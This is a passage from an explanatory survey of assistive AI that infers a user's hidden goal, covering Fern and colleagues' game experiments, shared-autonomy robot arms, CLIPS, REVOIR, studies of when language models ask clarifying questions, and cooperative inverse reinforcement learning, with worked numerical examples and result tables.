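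All these scores depend on a human model, but a new assistant has no data about its user. Counting how often the user takes each action in each situation would give poor estimates for a long time, because many situations come up rarely. Fern and colleagues therefore start from the Boltzmann formula. They treat its probabilities as if they came from α₀ imaginary observations, and add real observations as they come in.

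Suppose α₀ = 10. In the first kitchen example, a pancake-maker took the eggs first with probability 0.47, which now counts as 4.7 imaginary observations out of 10. If a real cook starts pancakes with the eggs ten times in a row, the estimate rises to 14.7/20, or about 0.74. The formula alone treats eggs and flour as equally good first steps, and the counts of real observations adjust the estimate to this cook's habit of starting with the eggs. In the experiments, the formula alone was accurate enough to make the assistant useful from the start.

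### Opening doors

Twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University tried the assistant in two small computer games. In the "doorman" game, the player walks around a grid of 49 squares to collect something, such as wood, food or gold. Doors separate neighbouring squares, and an open door closes after one time step. The player loses a point for each door they open, but after each of the player's moves, the assistant can open one door without a penalty.

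The program picked a goal for each round, showed it to the player and hid it from the assistant.

| Assistant | Player's actions saved |
|---|---|
| opens a random door | 25% |
| uses QMDP with the default human model | 51% |
| uses rollouts | 55% |
| knows the goal | 78% |

The figures for random doors and for known goals are reference points, not results from the students. Even an assistant that knows the goal cannot save everything, because the player always opens the first door. Excluding that door, the tested assistant saved 65%. The small advantage of rollouts may come from the human model, because the rollouts used the latest version and the QMDP scores used the default. Rollouts were slower, at 0.06 seconds per action against 0.002, but a player would hardly notice.

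The students never played without help, because data from people was expensive to collect. The percentages compare their play with the shortest possible unaided solution, which the program computed. People don't always find the shortest route, so the assistant may have saved them more than the figures suggest.

With rollouts, players' average savings ranged from 46% to 63%. Some students took the same route every time, whichever door was open, while others were willing to switch. The game often offers two equally short routes, and a player with a fixed habit will accept help with only one of them, so the assistant has to learn that habit. When players strayed from the shortest route, the assistant still saved about half of their actions. In a survey afterwards, the students said they liked that it tolerated detours.

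### Cooking

In the kitchen game, the player follows one of eight recipes. Six ingredients are behind the doors of two shelves, and only one door can be open at a time. The ingredients can come out in any order, but the player has to mix them before heating. The assistant can open doors, fetch, mix, heat and bake, and it can take several actions in a row before handing the turn back. It cannot pour anything into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible, and it cannot put anything back on a shelf.

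In a first trial in 2006, with seven recipes, the assistant saved players about 40% of their actions, less than in the doorman game. Fern and colleagues attributed this to the recipes, most of which shared ingredients, like the eggs in the first kitchen example. Fetching the wrong thing also made extra work for the player, so the assistant often did nothing.

In the later trial with eight recipes, QMDP saved 54% and rollouts saved 64%, both with the default human model. The rollout assistant acted sooner, while the QMDP assistant tended to wait until one recipe was much likelier than the others. In 2007 Fern and colleagues were still trying to find out why. One possible reason is that QMDP evaluates waiting as if well-informed help will follow at the next step, so little seems to be lost by waiting. Rollouts simulate a future in which an assistant that waits now never helps. That assumption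 is just as wrong, but here it led the assistant to help earlier, which saved more work.

### What deeper search added

Fern and colleagues also tested sparse look-ahead, but only with simulated players that imitated the students' recorded behaviour. The search settings in the table all used two samples at each step:

| Method | Doorman: saved | Seconds per action | Kitchen: saved | Seconds per action |
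|---|---|---|---|---|
| rollouts alone | 54.3% | 0.03 | 63.8% | 0.01 |
| shallower look-ahead | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.19 |
| deeper look-ahead | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 1.00 |

In the doorman game, the deepest search gained eight percentage points over rollouts alone but took about 84 times as long. Waiting 2.6 seconds before each door would probably annoy players more than having to open it themselves. In the kitchen, deeper search took about 77 times as long and made no real difference.

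Even the gain in the doorman game may be an overestimate. The search drew its imagined human actions from the same model that controlled the simulated player, so its human model was exactly right. Fern and colleagues wrote in 2007 that it remained to be seen whether the benefit would hold with real people, whose behaviour the assistant can only model approximately.

### Finding folders

The third test used records of real office work. In 2006, Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich built a program that suggests three folders whenever someone opens or saves a file. The file window starts in the first suggested folder, so the user needs no clicks if that folder is the right one. Reaching either of the others takes one click. The program reduced the average number of clicks from 2.6 with the Windows default to 1.37.

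It had two weaknesses. It could only suggest folders that the user had visited before, or the folders containing them. It also made its suggestions only once, and if the user ignored them and started clicking through the folders, it didn't use those clicks to revise them. In a hidden-goal model, each click is evidence about the destination, so the assistant can update its belief and suggest again.

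Fern and colleagues allowed for new folders by mixing the old program's probabilities with an equal probability for every folder. They weighted the old program by the share of past requests that had gone to a folder already in use. The assistant spreads its guesses widely early in a project, when most folders are new, and relies more on the user's history later.

They ran four versions on 810 recorded requests in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The average number of clicks was:

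| Folders considered | Suggest once | Suggest again after each click |
|---|---|---|
| only those used before | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| all folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Over all 810 requests, users needed about 1,000 clicks with the full assistant and about 1,110 with the older program. The two changes together saved more clicks than the sum of their separate savings. That makes sense, because when someone heads for a new folder, their first clicks are useful only if the assistant can suggest that folder.

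The test used real requests but simulated the user's clicks. The simulated user accepted any suggestion that shortened the route and otherwise took the best route by hand. A real user might overlook a suggestion, or take longer to read three folder names than to make one more click. The earlier program, which used no hidden-goal model, had already achieved most of the improvement over Windows.

The entropy bound is of little use here. With 226 equally likely folders, it allows up to seven refusals, but the average user needed only 2.6 clicks even without the new program. The bound is most informative when a task takes many more steps than log₂ of the number of goals.

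### What the tests leave open

Fern and colleagues point out that simpler programs, each written for a single task, could also handle the three tasks they chose. They wanted to show that one general method could work in all three. The results support that for people who are good at the task.

All twelve players were computer science graduate students, and the games were easy to play well. The Boltzmann formula suits such players because their actions make their goals clear. For a beginner or someone with dementia, the same action could be a mistake, and the assistant might become confident about the wrong goal. The simulated folder user never made mistakes. The students played for a single session, so the tests give little evidence of how much the assistant would gain from learning a user's habits over weeks.

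Twelve people are enough to show that an assistant can save about half of the actions in these games, but not to settle smaller questions, such as whether rollouts are better than QMDP in the doorman game. The gap there was four points, while the averages for individual students differed by 17 points.

The experiments' goals and actions also made the assistant's job easier. It had a complete list of possible goals, the players could not change theirs, and it could not ask questions. Short-sighted scores go wrong mainly when the assistant must accept a short-term loss to get information, as in the tea-or-coffee problem, and the experiments left out such choices. They do show that an assistant can help with many useful tasks without facing those choices.

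### Pointing, teaching and other interfaces

Designers of software interfaces have begun to use the same approach. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes a user and an assistant who take turns acting on a shared task. Each has hidden states, such as the user's goal or the assistant's belief about it. In the general version, both can choose their policies, and their rewards may differ. If the designer already has a model of how the user behaves, the designer needs to find only the assistant's policy, and the problem becomes a POMDP, as in the work of Fern and colleagues.

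One example is moving a cursor to a target on a line. The user can only press left or right, and presses the wrong way with probability ε. The assistant decides how far the cursor jumps. Each press loses one point, so the assistant should reach the target in as few presses as possible. It keeps a probability distribution over the targets and, after each press, moves the cursor to where the next press will give the most information about the target.

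Suppose there are eight equally likely targets and the cursor starts in the middle. If the user never makes a mistake, each press halves the number of remaining targets, as in the proof about refusals, and three presses identify the target. If the user errs with probability ε = 0.1, a press to the right raises the belief in the right half only to 0.9. The best next cursor position is then between the sixth and seventh targets, where the probability splits most evenly. Each press now provides at most 0.53 bits of information, so finding the target takes longer.

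Unlike the assistants Fern and colleagues tested, this one chooses its actions for the information they will bring. The user has to press a button on every turn anyway, so the assistant can make each press more informative without asking for an extra one.

The same description covers ordinary mouse settings. A cursor that moves a fixed distance for each unit of hand movement follows a policy that ignores the targets and the belief. Most operating systems vary the distance with the speed of the hand, and some experimental techniques also use the positions of the targets. A designer can write all of these as policies for one problem and compare them on the same simulated user.

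In another example, a program teaches foreign words, and the hidden quantity is the learner's memory. The program estimates how likely the learner is to recall each word and chooses which one to show next. It is rewarded only for the number of words the learner still knows on the day of an exam, so it has to introduce plenty of words, but not so many that the learner forgets them. A short-sighted score would be useless here, because no step before the exam earns a reward.

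Gori and colleagues provide a software library, CoopIHC, for building and simulating such models. They ran their examples with simulated users, so they showed that the models work as programs, but not that the resulting assistants benefit people. They expect the approach to suit well-defined tasks better than open-ended ones. Computation also becomes a more serious obstacle when the user's strategy is not fixed in advance, because the general problem is then NEXP-hard, so provably no algorithm solves every case quickly. For Fern and Tadepalli's PSPACE-complete problems, this is strongly suspected but not proven.

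## Robot arms and spoken instructions: helping before the goal is certain

In Fern and colleagues' games, the player and the assistant took turns. When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps, both move the same arm at once, many times a second. Robotics researchers call this shared autonomy. It can help people with limited use of their arms, for whom controlling a robot manually is slow. The joystick may have only two axes, while the robot's hand can move in three directions and turn in three ways. The user then has to switch between three modes, each controlling two of the six movements, to bring a fork to a plate.

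### Predict one goal, then blend

A common method first predicts what the user is reaching for and then mixes two commands:

motion = α · robot's command + (1 − α) · user's command

The weight α depends on the robot's confidence in its prediction. One way to measure confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a fixed limit. If D is 30 cm, the robot gives no help until the hand is within 30 cm of a target. By then the user may have moved the hand most of the way.

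*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extends a method from a 2015 conference paper. The method uses the robot's whole belief about the user's goal instead of a single prediction. The model is an assistance POMDP in which the world state is the position of the robot's hand and the goal is one of the objects on the table. The robot sees the user's joystick command before choosing its own.

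Ideally, the robot would follow the policy with the lowest expected cost, where cost is reward with the sign reversed. But the hand can be anywhere and move in any direction, which makes the exact calculation intractable. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. Instead of looking for one policy with the lowest average cost over all goals, it finds the lowest cost for each goal separately and then takes the average:

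Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x) ≤ V*(b)

V_g(x) is the lowest cost from hand position x if the robot knows the goal is g, and V*(b) is the lowest expected cost if it has only the belief b. The left side assumes the robot can use a different policy for each goal, as if it knew in hindsight what the user wanted. When only the goal is hidden, the left side is the QMDP estimate with costs in place of rewards, so it can again underestimate the true cost but never overestimate it.

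The robot calculates V_g as if the user will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish the task alone. This assumption gives a simple formula, so the robot can update its belief and its motion 50 times a second. The rollouts in Fern and colleagues' assistant were based on the opposite assumption, that the assistant would never help again.

### Two objects in the same direction

Suppose the hand is 50 cm from a cup and 50 cm from a bowl. The cup is ahead and to the left, the bowl is ahead and to the right, and they are 60 cm apart. The robot thinks both are equally likely and measures cost by the distance left to travel. It can move the hand 10 cm:

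| Move | Left to the cup | Left to the bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight to the cup | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 44.1 cm |
| straight ahead | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm |

Moving straight ahead is better, although it is not the shortest way to either object. A robot that had to pick one goal would have no reason to make this move.

The cost function that Javdani and colleagues use has a similar effect. Far from the objects, each goal pulls the hand towards it with a strength equal to its probability, and the robot follows the sum of the pulls. If the cup is directly to the left and the bowl directly to the right, equal pulls cancel out. If both are ahead, as in the example, only the sideways parts cancel:

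| Belief in the cup | Help if the objects are left and right | Help if both are ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each number is the strength of the robot's push as a share of its strength if the goal were certain. The robot helps immediately when the possible goals require the same movement and holds back when they require opposite ones, without a separate rule for when to start helping.

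### What a push on the joystick reveals

The robot updates its belief with a version of the Boltzmann formula written in terms of cost:

π(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

Here u is the user's command, Q_g is the cost of giving that command and then continuing as well as possible, and V_g is the cost of the best command. Like Fern and colleagues, Javdani and colleagues calculate both costs for a user working without help.

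In the example, suppose each wasted centimetre carries a penalty of 0.1. A 10 cm push straight towards the cup wastes nothing if the user wants the cup and 8.2 cm if they want the bowl. The robot multiplies its belief in the bowl by exp(−0.82), or 0.44, and rescaling then raises its belief in the cup from 0.5 to 0.69. If the robot stays still and the user makes a second push of the same kind, that belief rises to 0.86.

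The robot must infer the goal only from the user's commands, not from the path of its own hand. Otherwise, a robot that thought the cup was the likely goal would move its hand towards the cup, treat that movement as evidence, and become more certain without learning anything from the user.

A robot using QMDP never gives up progress to learn the goal, but Javdani and colleagues argue that this does little harm here, because the user keeps giving commands anyway. To gather more information, the robot would have to move the hand to where the commands for different goals differ most, which users would probably find annoying.

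### Faster, but not always more popular

Javdani and colleagues tested the method in three experiments. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used a robot arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with blending and once with the new method. They were faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less.

But they tended to prefer blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method). With ten people this preference was not statistically significant, though they felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant said the new method was a little faster after some practice, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Some of those who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and gave only small corrections, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot.

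The second experiment used a harder task. Twenty-three people without disabilities tried to spear one of three bites of food with a fork in the robot's hand, and all but one were able to complete the study. They made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, the new method, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

People succeeded more often with the new method than with direct control or blending, and they took less time and moved the joystick less. Blending gave no help for 69% of the time. On average, it took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level it needed to start helping, while a whole attempt with the new method took 18.5 seconds. This time, people also preferred the new method to blending.

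The results of the two experiments may differ because the tasks required turning at different stages. To spear any of the bites, the user first had to point the fork downwards, which took several mode switches. The new method could turn the fork immediately, because every bite required it. Blending could not help until the user had finished this step, which was the hardest. In the grasping task, the hand needed little turning until it was near an object, and by then blending had recognised which object the user wanted.

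Full autonomy was the fastest of the four methods, but participants tended to rank it below direct control. One complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With the new method, if the camera had misjudged the position of a bite, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

In the third experiment, a person and a robot worked side by side on four gift boxes. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped it, but they could not easily work on the same box at once. The robot had to predict which box the person would choose and go to a different one. The predict-then-act version waited until one box was at least 50% likely, picked another and did not change course. A third version stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 26 people:

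| | Fixed order | Predict, then act | Whole belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| time until the robot finished | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| time until both finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| trials with a collision | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The study counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. The whole-belief robot avoided all collisions because it kept watching the person and could change its plan. People waited an average of only 0.5 seconds for it, compared with 1.6 seconds for the fixed order, but constant replanning made the robot slow. People's ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, and the method itself had no clear effect.

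Acting on the whole belief is therefore most useful when the hard part of a task comes early and is the same for every likely goal. Acting on a single predicted goal may work as well or better when the robot can recognise the goal before the hard part begins, or can move much faster once it commits to a plan.

### Goals that are not on a list

In all three experiments, the robot had a complete list of goals, which is hard to provide in a real kitchen. Someone who has just picked up a sponge may want to clean a plate, and someone who has just opened the oven may want to put food in it. Some methods don't need a list because they don't infer a goal. Those based on empowerment, for example, try to keep the user's options open.

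Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, keep goal inference but let the list change. They use a particle filter, a standard way to track something hidden with a changing set of weighted guesses, or particles. Here each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven". The robot repeats four steps:

1. A large language model receives a description of the scene and a record of earlier goals, and proposes what the user might want next.
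2. The program groups proposals that mean the same thing. It stops reading new ones when they mostly repeat what it has already seen.
3. The robot compares the direction of the user's joystick command with the motion it would make for each goal, and raises the weights of the goals that match.
4. If the command points away from the motion for every goal, the robot gives full control back to the user. The language model takes the failure into account in its next proposals.

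The program stops collecting proposals when its estimate of coverage reaches 0.95. This estimate is 1 minus the share of proposals that have come up only once. Suppose the model's first proposal is to put the sponge in the microwave, and its next 19 are to clean the plate (12 times) or put the sponge in the sink (7 times). Coverage is then 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The program drops the microwave proposal and starts with a weight of 12/19, or 0.63, for cleaning the plate and 0.37 for the sink. A system with a fixed list is the special case in which the first two steps happen only once, before the task begins.

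The robot also needs a way to help with goals that nobody anticipated. The language model writes a short program for each one, and when the user has to do a task by hand, the robot records the motion as an example for the program's next version.

However, the method gives up the main advantage of the earlier one, because it helps only with the most likely goal, and only once that goal's weight passes 0.8. Even then, α is only 0.1, so that the user can always override the robot. This is predict-then-blend with an open list of goals, and it could leave the user without help in the situation where the fork had to be turned first.

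Fu and colleagues tested it with 12 people from a university campus. They compared it with direct control and two other recent systems, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER predicts a goal and then takes over, while with SAPS the user stated the goal in words. On tasks for which the robots had prior training or ready-made skills, the new method succeeded more often than CASPER and SAPS and took less time. It was no faster than direct control, but people spent less of that time using the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred it to the other three.

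On tasks new to the robots, SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time, while the new method reached 100% by the third attempt. But participants repeated these tasks only with the new method, so part of the improvement may have come from their own practice.

### Which red key?

A spoken request can be evidence about a goal, just as a push on a joystick can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a system called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) that combines what people say with how they move. In one test puzzle, coloured gems are behind locked doors, and a key opens any door of its own colour. The human walks a few steps and asks for the red key, but there are three red keys, so a program that took the words literally would have to pick one arbitrarily.

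CLIPS assumes that the human has made a plan for both of them and is describing part of it. This differs from the human in Fern and colleagues' model, who takes no notice of the assistant. But the human model is still fixed, so the assistant still faces a POMDP. The model works as follows:

1. The human has a goal and makes a joint plan for reaching it. Better pairs of actions are likelier, according to the Boltzmann formula.
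2. At each step, the human may speak. If so, they choose a few important actions from the next part of the plan, such as handing over a key.
3. They put those actions into words. A language model estimates how likely they would be to use any particular sentence.

CLIPS infers the goal by running this model in reverse. It lists the possible goals and plans, and after each step it updates their weights by Bayes' rule, using the human's movement and anything the human said.

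With invented numbers, suppose three gems are equally likely. The plans for the yellow and blue gems use different red keys, and the plan for the green gem uses none. The human has walked in a direction that suits yellow and green:

| Gem | Probability of the words | Probability of the movement | Belief from words alone | Belief from movement alone | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
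| blue | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| green | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The words make green unlikely and the movement makes blue unlikely. Only the two together suggest that the human wants the yellow gem and therefore needs the key for it.

As in shared autonomy, the assistant has to ignore its own actions when inferring what the human wants. The joint plan includes actions for the assistant, so if it has been standing still and counts that as evidence, it will infer that the human wants something that needs no help. CLIPS avoids this by treating the assistant's past actions as choices made outside the model, which carry no evidence about the plan.

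CLIPS then uses QMDP to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. In one problem, the human asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. The human might want either the blue gem or the green one, so CLIPS unlocks the door that leads to both. It can also do more than the human requests. When the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, CLIPS fetches both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with simpler methods on 30 of these puzzles. They also gave 100 people 15 of the puzzles each and asked what the human wanted and how the assistant should help. In the table, "right help found" is the share of the best helping actions that each method chose, and the last column gives the steps needed to reach the goal, relative to CLIPS.

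| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Right help found | Length of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| movements only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| literal reading, most efficient key or door | – | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | – |
| people | 0.67 | 85% | – |

There were four gems, so guessing at random would give the true one a probability of 0.25. Even perfect inference could not reach 1, because some of the situations fit more than one goal. People's average answers correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help.

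In a second test, the assistant helped with 25 household problems, such as laying a table. The human might put down three plates and ask for "the forks and knives", and the assistant had to infer that it should bring three of each. Using both words and movements, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from movements alone.

The tests favoured CLIPS in some ways. The researchers designed the problems around the kinds of ambiguity it can resolve, and the simulated human followed the kind of joint plan it assumes. The goals and plans were also few enough to check every one. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

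### Asking instead of guessing

CLIPS can't ask which key the human means. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that lets assistants built on language models ask clarifying questions. REVOIR also treats the task as an assistance POMDP, with the user's intention as the hidden goal.

A language model proposes several readings of the request and gives each one a weight. REVOIR then simulates asking a question. For each reading, it predicts the user's answer, updates the weights, drafts a new response and estimates how good that response would be. It asks only if the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for the question and the answer, is better than that of acting now. In one experiment, there was no penalty for a question of up to 100 words or an answer of up to 50, and the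 penalty increased with length beyond those limits.

This differs from asking the question that would reduce uncertainty the most. If two mugs are equally likely to be the user's favourite, asking which one it is would provide one bit of information, but the answer wouldn't help the robot choose between them if only one is clean.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepares meals for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the new user's preferences. A model trained specially for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, nearly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

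REVOIR also asks less when the user can correct it afterwards. In the tea-or-coffee problem, suppose the human can exchange a wrong drink for the right one at a loss of 3 points. At p = 0.6, fetching tea at once earns 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 8.8 points on average, more than the 8 from asking first. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible.

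Like the simple procedure in the tea-or-coffee problem, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss plans whose benefit appears later. In the kitchen it had to ask all its questions before it started to cook, and all its users were simulated.

### How often language models ask

Without a method like REVOIR, language models often answer when they could ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", since several actresses have had the role. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When told to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

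These figures may overstate the gap, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and the instruction to answer may have discouraged them from asking. The models were also old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. But more reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the newer GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it asked for clarification less often. They suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

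Models that carry out longer tasks differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test in which three models did simulated office work from incomplete instructions and could ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions and Claude's came 50% of the way through, by which time a wrong guess could already have wasted a lot of work.

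Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also provides some evidence from real use. It covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A sensible policy would do this if harder tasks leave more doubt about what the user wants, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

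Many questions are about the plan or approach rather than the goal. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three smaller open-weight models asked an average of two to six questions each, mostly about how a plan fitted the person's goals. For one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fewer than 20% of the questions were purely to clarify the goals.

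More recent models can find out most of what they need if they are told to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 100 programming projects based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The initial request left out important details. Each model first questioned a simulated client, with no set limit, and then had to build the software without further help. In a separate run that also started from the end of the questioning, the model answered questions about what the client wanted.

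| Model | Score for understanding the client | Projects that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |

Across the nine models, those that understood the client better also delivered more working projects, with a correlation of 0.89. Better questions may have led to better software, or stronger models may simply be better at both. GPT-6 Astra could explain most of what the clients wanted but still failed a third of the projects, so understanding alone was not enough.

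## When the human also plans around the assistant

In an assistance POMDP, the human's behaviour follows a fixed rule. The cook takes the flour because pancakes need it, without considering what the robot will infer. But a cook who knows that the robot is watching, and who could start with either the eggs or the flour, might choose the flour because only the flour shows the robot which dish to help with.

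### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a second decision-maker. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from their behaviour, usually on the assumption that they act as if nobody were watching. The cooperative version, or assistance game, drops that assumption. The game is a list of parts:

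⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

As before, S and T are the world states and transitions, but T now depends on the actions of both the human (A_H) and the robot (A_R). R is the shared reward function, Θ is the set of possible values of its parameters θ, P₀ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, and γ discounts later rewards. This list omits the human model π, which Fern and colleagues' list included, because the human's policy is now part of the solution.

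At the start, only the human sees θ, while the robot knows the probability of each possible value. At each step, both see the state and act at the same time, then see each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward. Teaching and learning can both increase this total because a robot that knows θ can help more, even though the reward function has no term for either.

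A robot can share the human's reward without adopting the human's desires. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not end up wanting coffee for itself.

### A demonstration that teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that the most efficient behaviour can be a poor demonstration. A human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ points each, and staples, worth 1 − θ points each, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

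An expert working alone would make two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each. Now take a human with θ = 0.49, who values staples slightly more:

| Human makes | Reward | Robot then makes | Reward | Total |
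|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1 from the robot. For any θ, one of each earns 51 in total, two staples earn 92(1 − θ) and two paperclips earn 92θ. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Once the robot knows that the human reasons this way, it should take "one of each" to mean that θ is somewhere in that range, not exactly 0.5, but its best reply is still 50 of each. Neither side can then do better by changing its policy alone.

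The average gain is small, from 69 points to about 69.3, because only 11% of the possible values of θ fall in that range. The example still proves that a robot designed to expect expert demonstrations can give its users a reason not to provide them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn quickly.

The differences were larger in a simulated navigation task. A human first steers a robot around a grid, and the robot then has to collect reward alone from a random starting point. In one example, the expert drives straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. A teaching demonstration also passes through a second good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had seen teaching demonstrations lost less reward than those that had seen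 expert demonstrations.

Teaching also depended on how the robot modelled the human, and worked best when the robot expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human's path, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that would lead to the same path.

### A coordinator who doesn't know the goal

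A planner looking for the best pair of policies has to choose both at once, because how well each one works depends on the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that the human and the robot both see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human that lists one action for every possible goal. The human then takes the action listed for their own goal.

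Only the coordinator now makes decisions, so the game has become a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the observation is the human's action. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the world state and the robot's belief, and the human's action depends only on those two and θ.

In the first kitchen example, the coordinator can assign any of the three fetches to each of the two dishes, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 rules. Here are four of them:

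| If pancakes | If omelette | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| flour | cheese | the dish |
| eggs | cheese | the dish |
| flour | eggs | the dish |
| eggs | eggs | nothing |

None of these rules wastes a fetch, but the first three settle the dish at once.

Each rule assigns one of the human's |A_H| actions to each of the |Θ| goals, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules. Eight recipes and six ingredients give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, and the coordinator also has to combine each rule with each of the robot's actions. The game is easier to solve than a general problem with two decision-makers who hold different information, but it is still intractable for all but tiny cases.

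Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to list the rules. Their method relies on the fact that the human knows everything the robot knows, and the goal as well. Planning works backwards from the end of the game, so when the planner considers a plan for the robot, it already has the robot's reply to each human action. It can then work out the human's best action for each goal separately:

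best action for θ = the a_H that maximises Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V_θ(s′, the robot's reply to a_H)

V_θ is the total reward that follows if the goal is θ. With eight recipes and six ingredients, the planner compares 8 × 6 = 48 values for each plan instead of trying 1.7 million rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each planning step takes less computation by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

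The same change allows for humans who make mistakes. Instead of assuming that the human takes the best action, the planner can use Boltzmann probabilities or any other rule based on the values of the actions. Fern and colleagues calculated those values for a person working alone, whereas here they include the help each action will bring.

Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a cooking game with two ingredients:

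| Recipes | Listing every rule | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three ingredients, the older method did not finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. A version of POMCP that uses the same idea handled seven ingredients. The number of possible plans for the robot still grows rapidly as games get longer. Laidlaw and colleagues later used deep learning for a much larger game.

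### Soup or sandwich

In one of these cooking games, the human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). In every round, the human and the robot each prepare one portion or do nothing.

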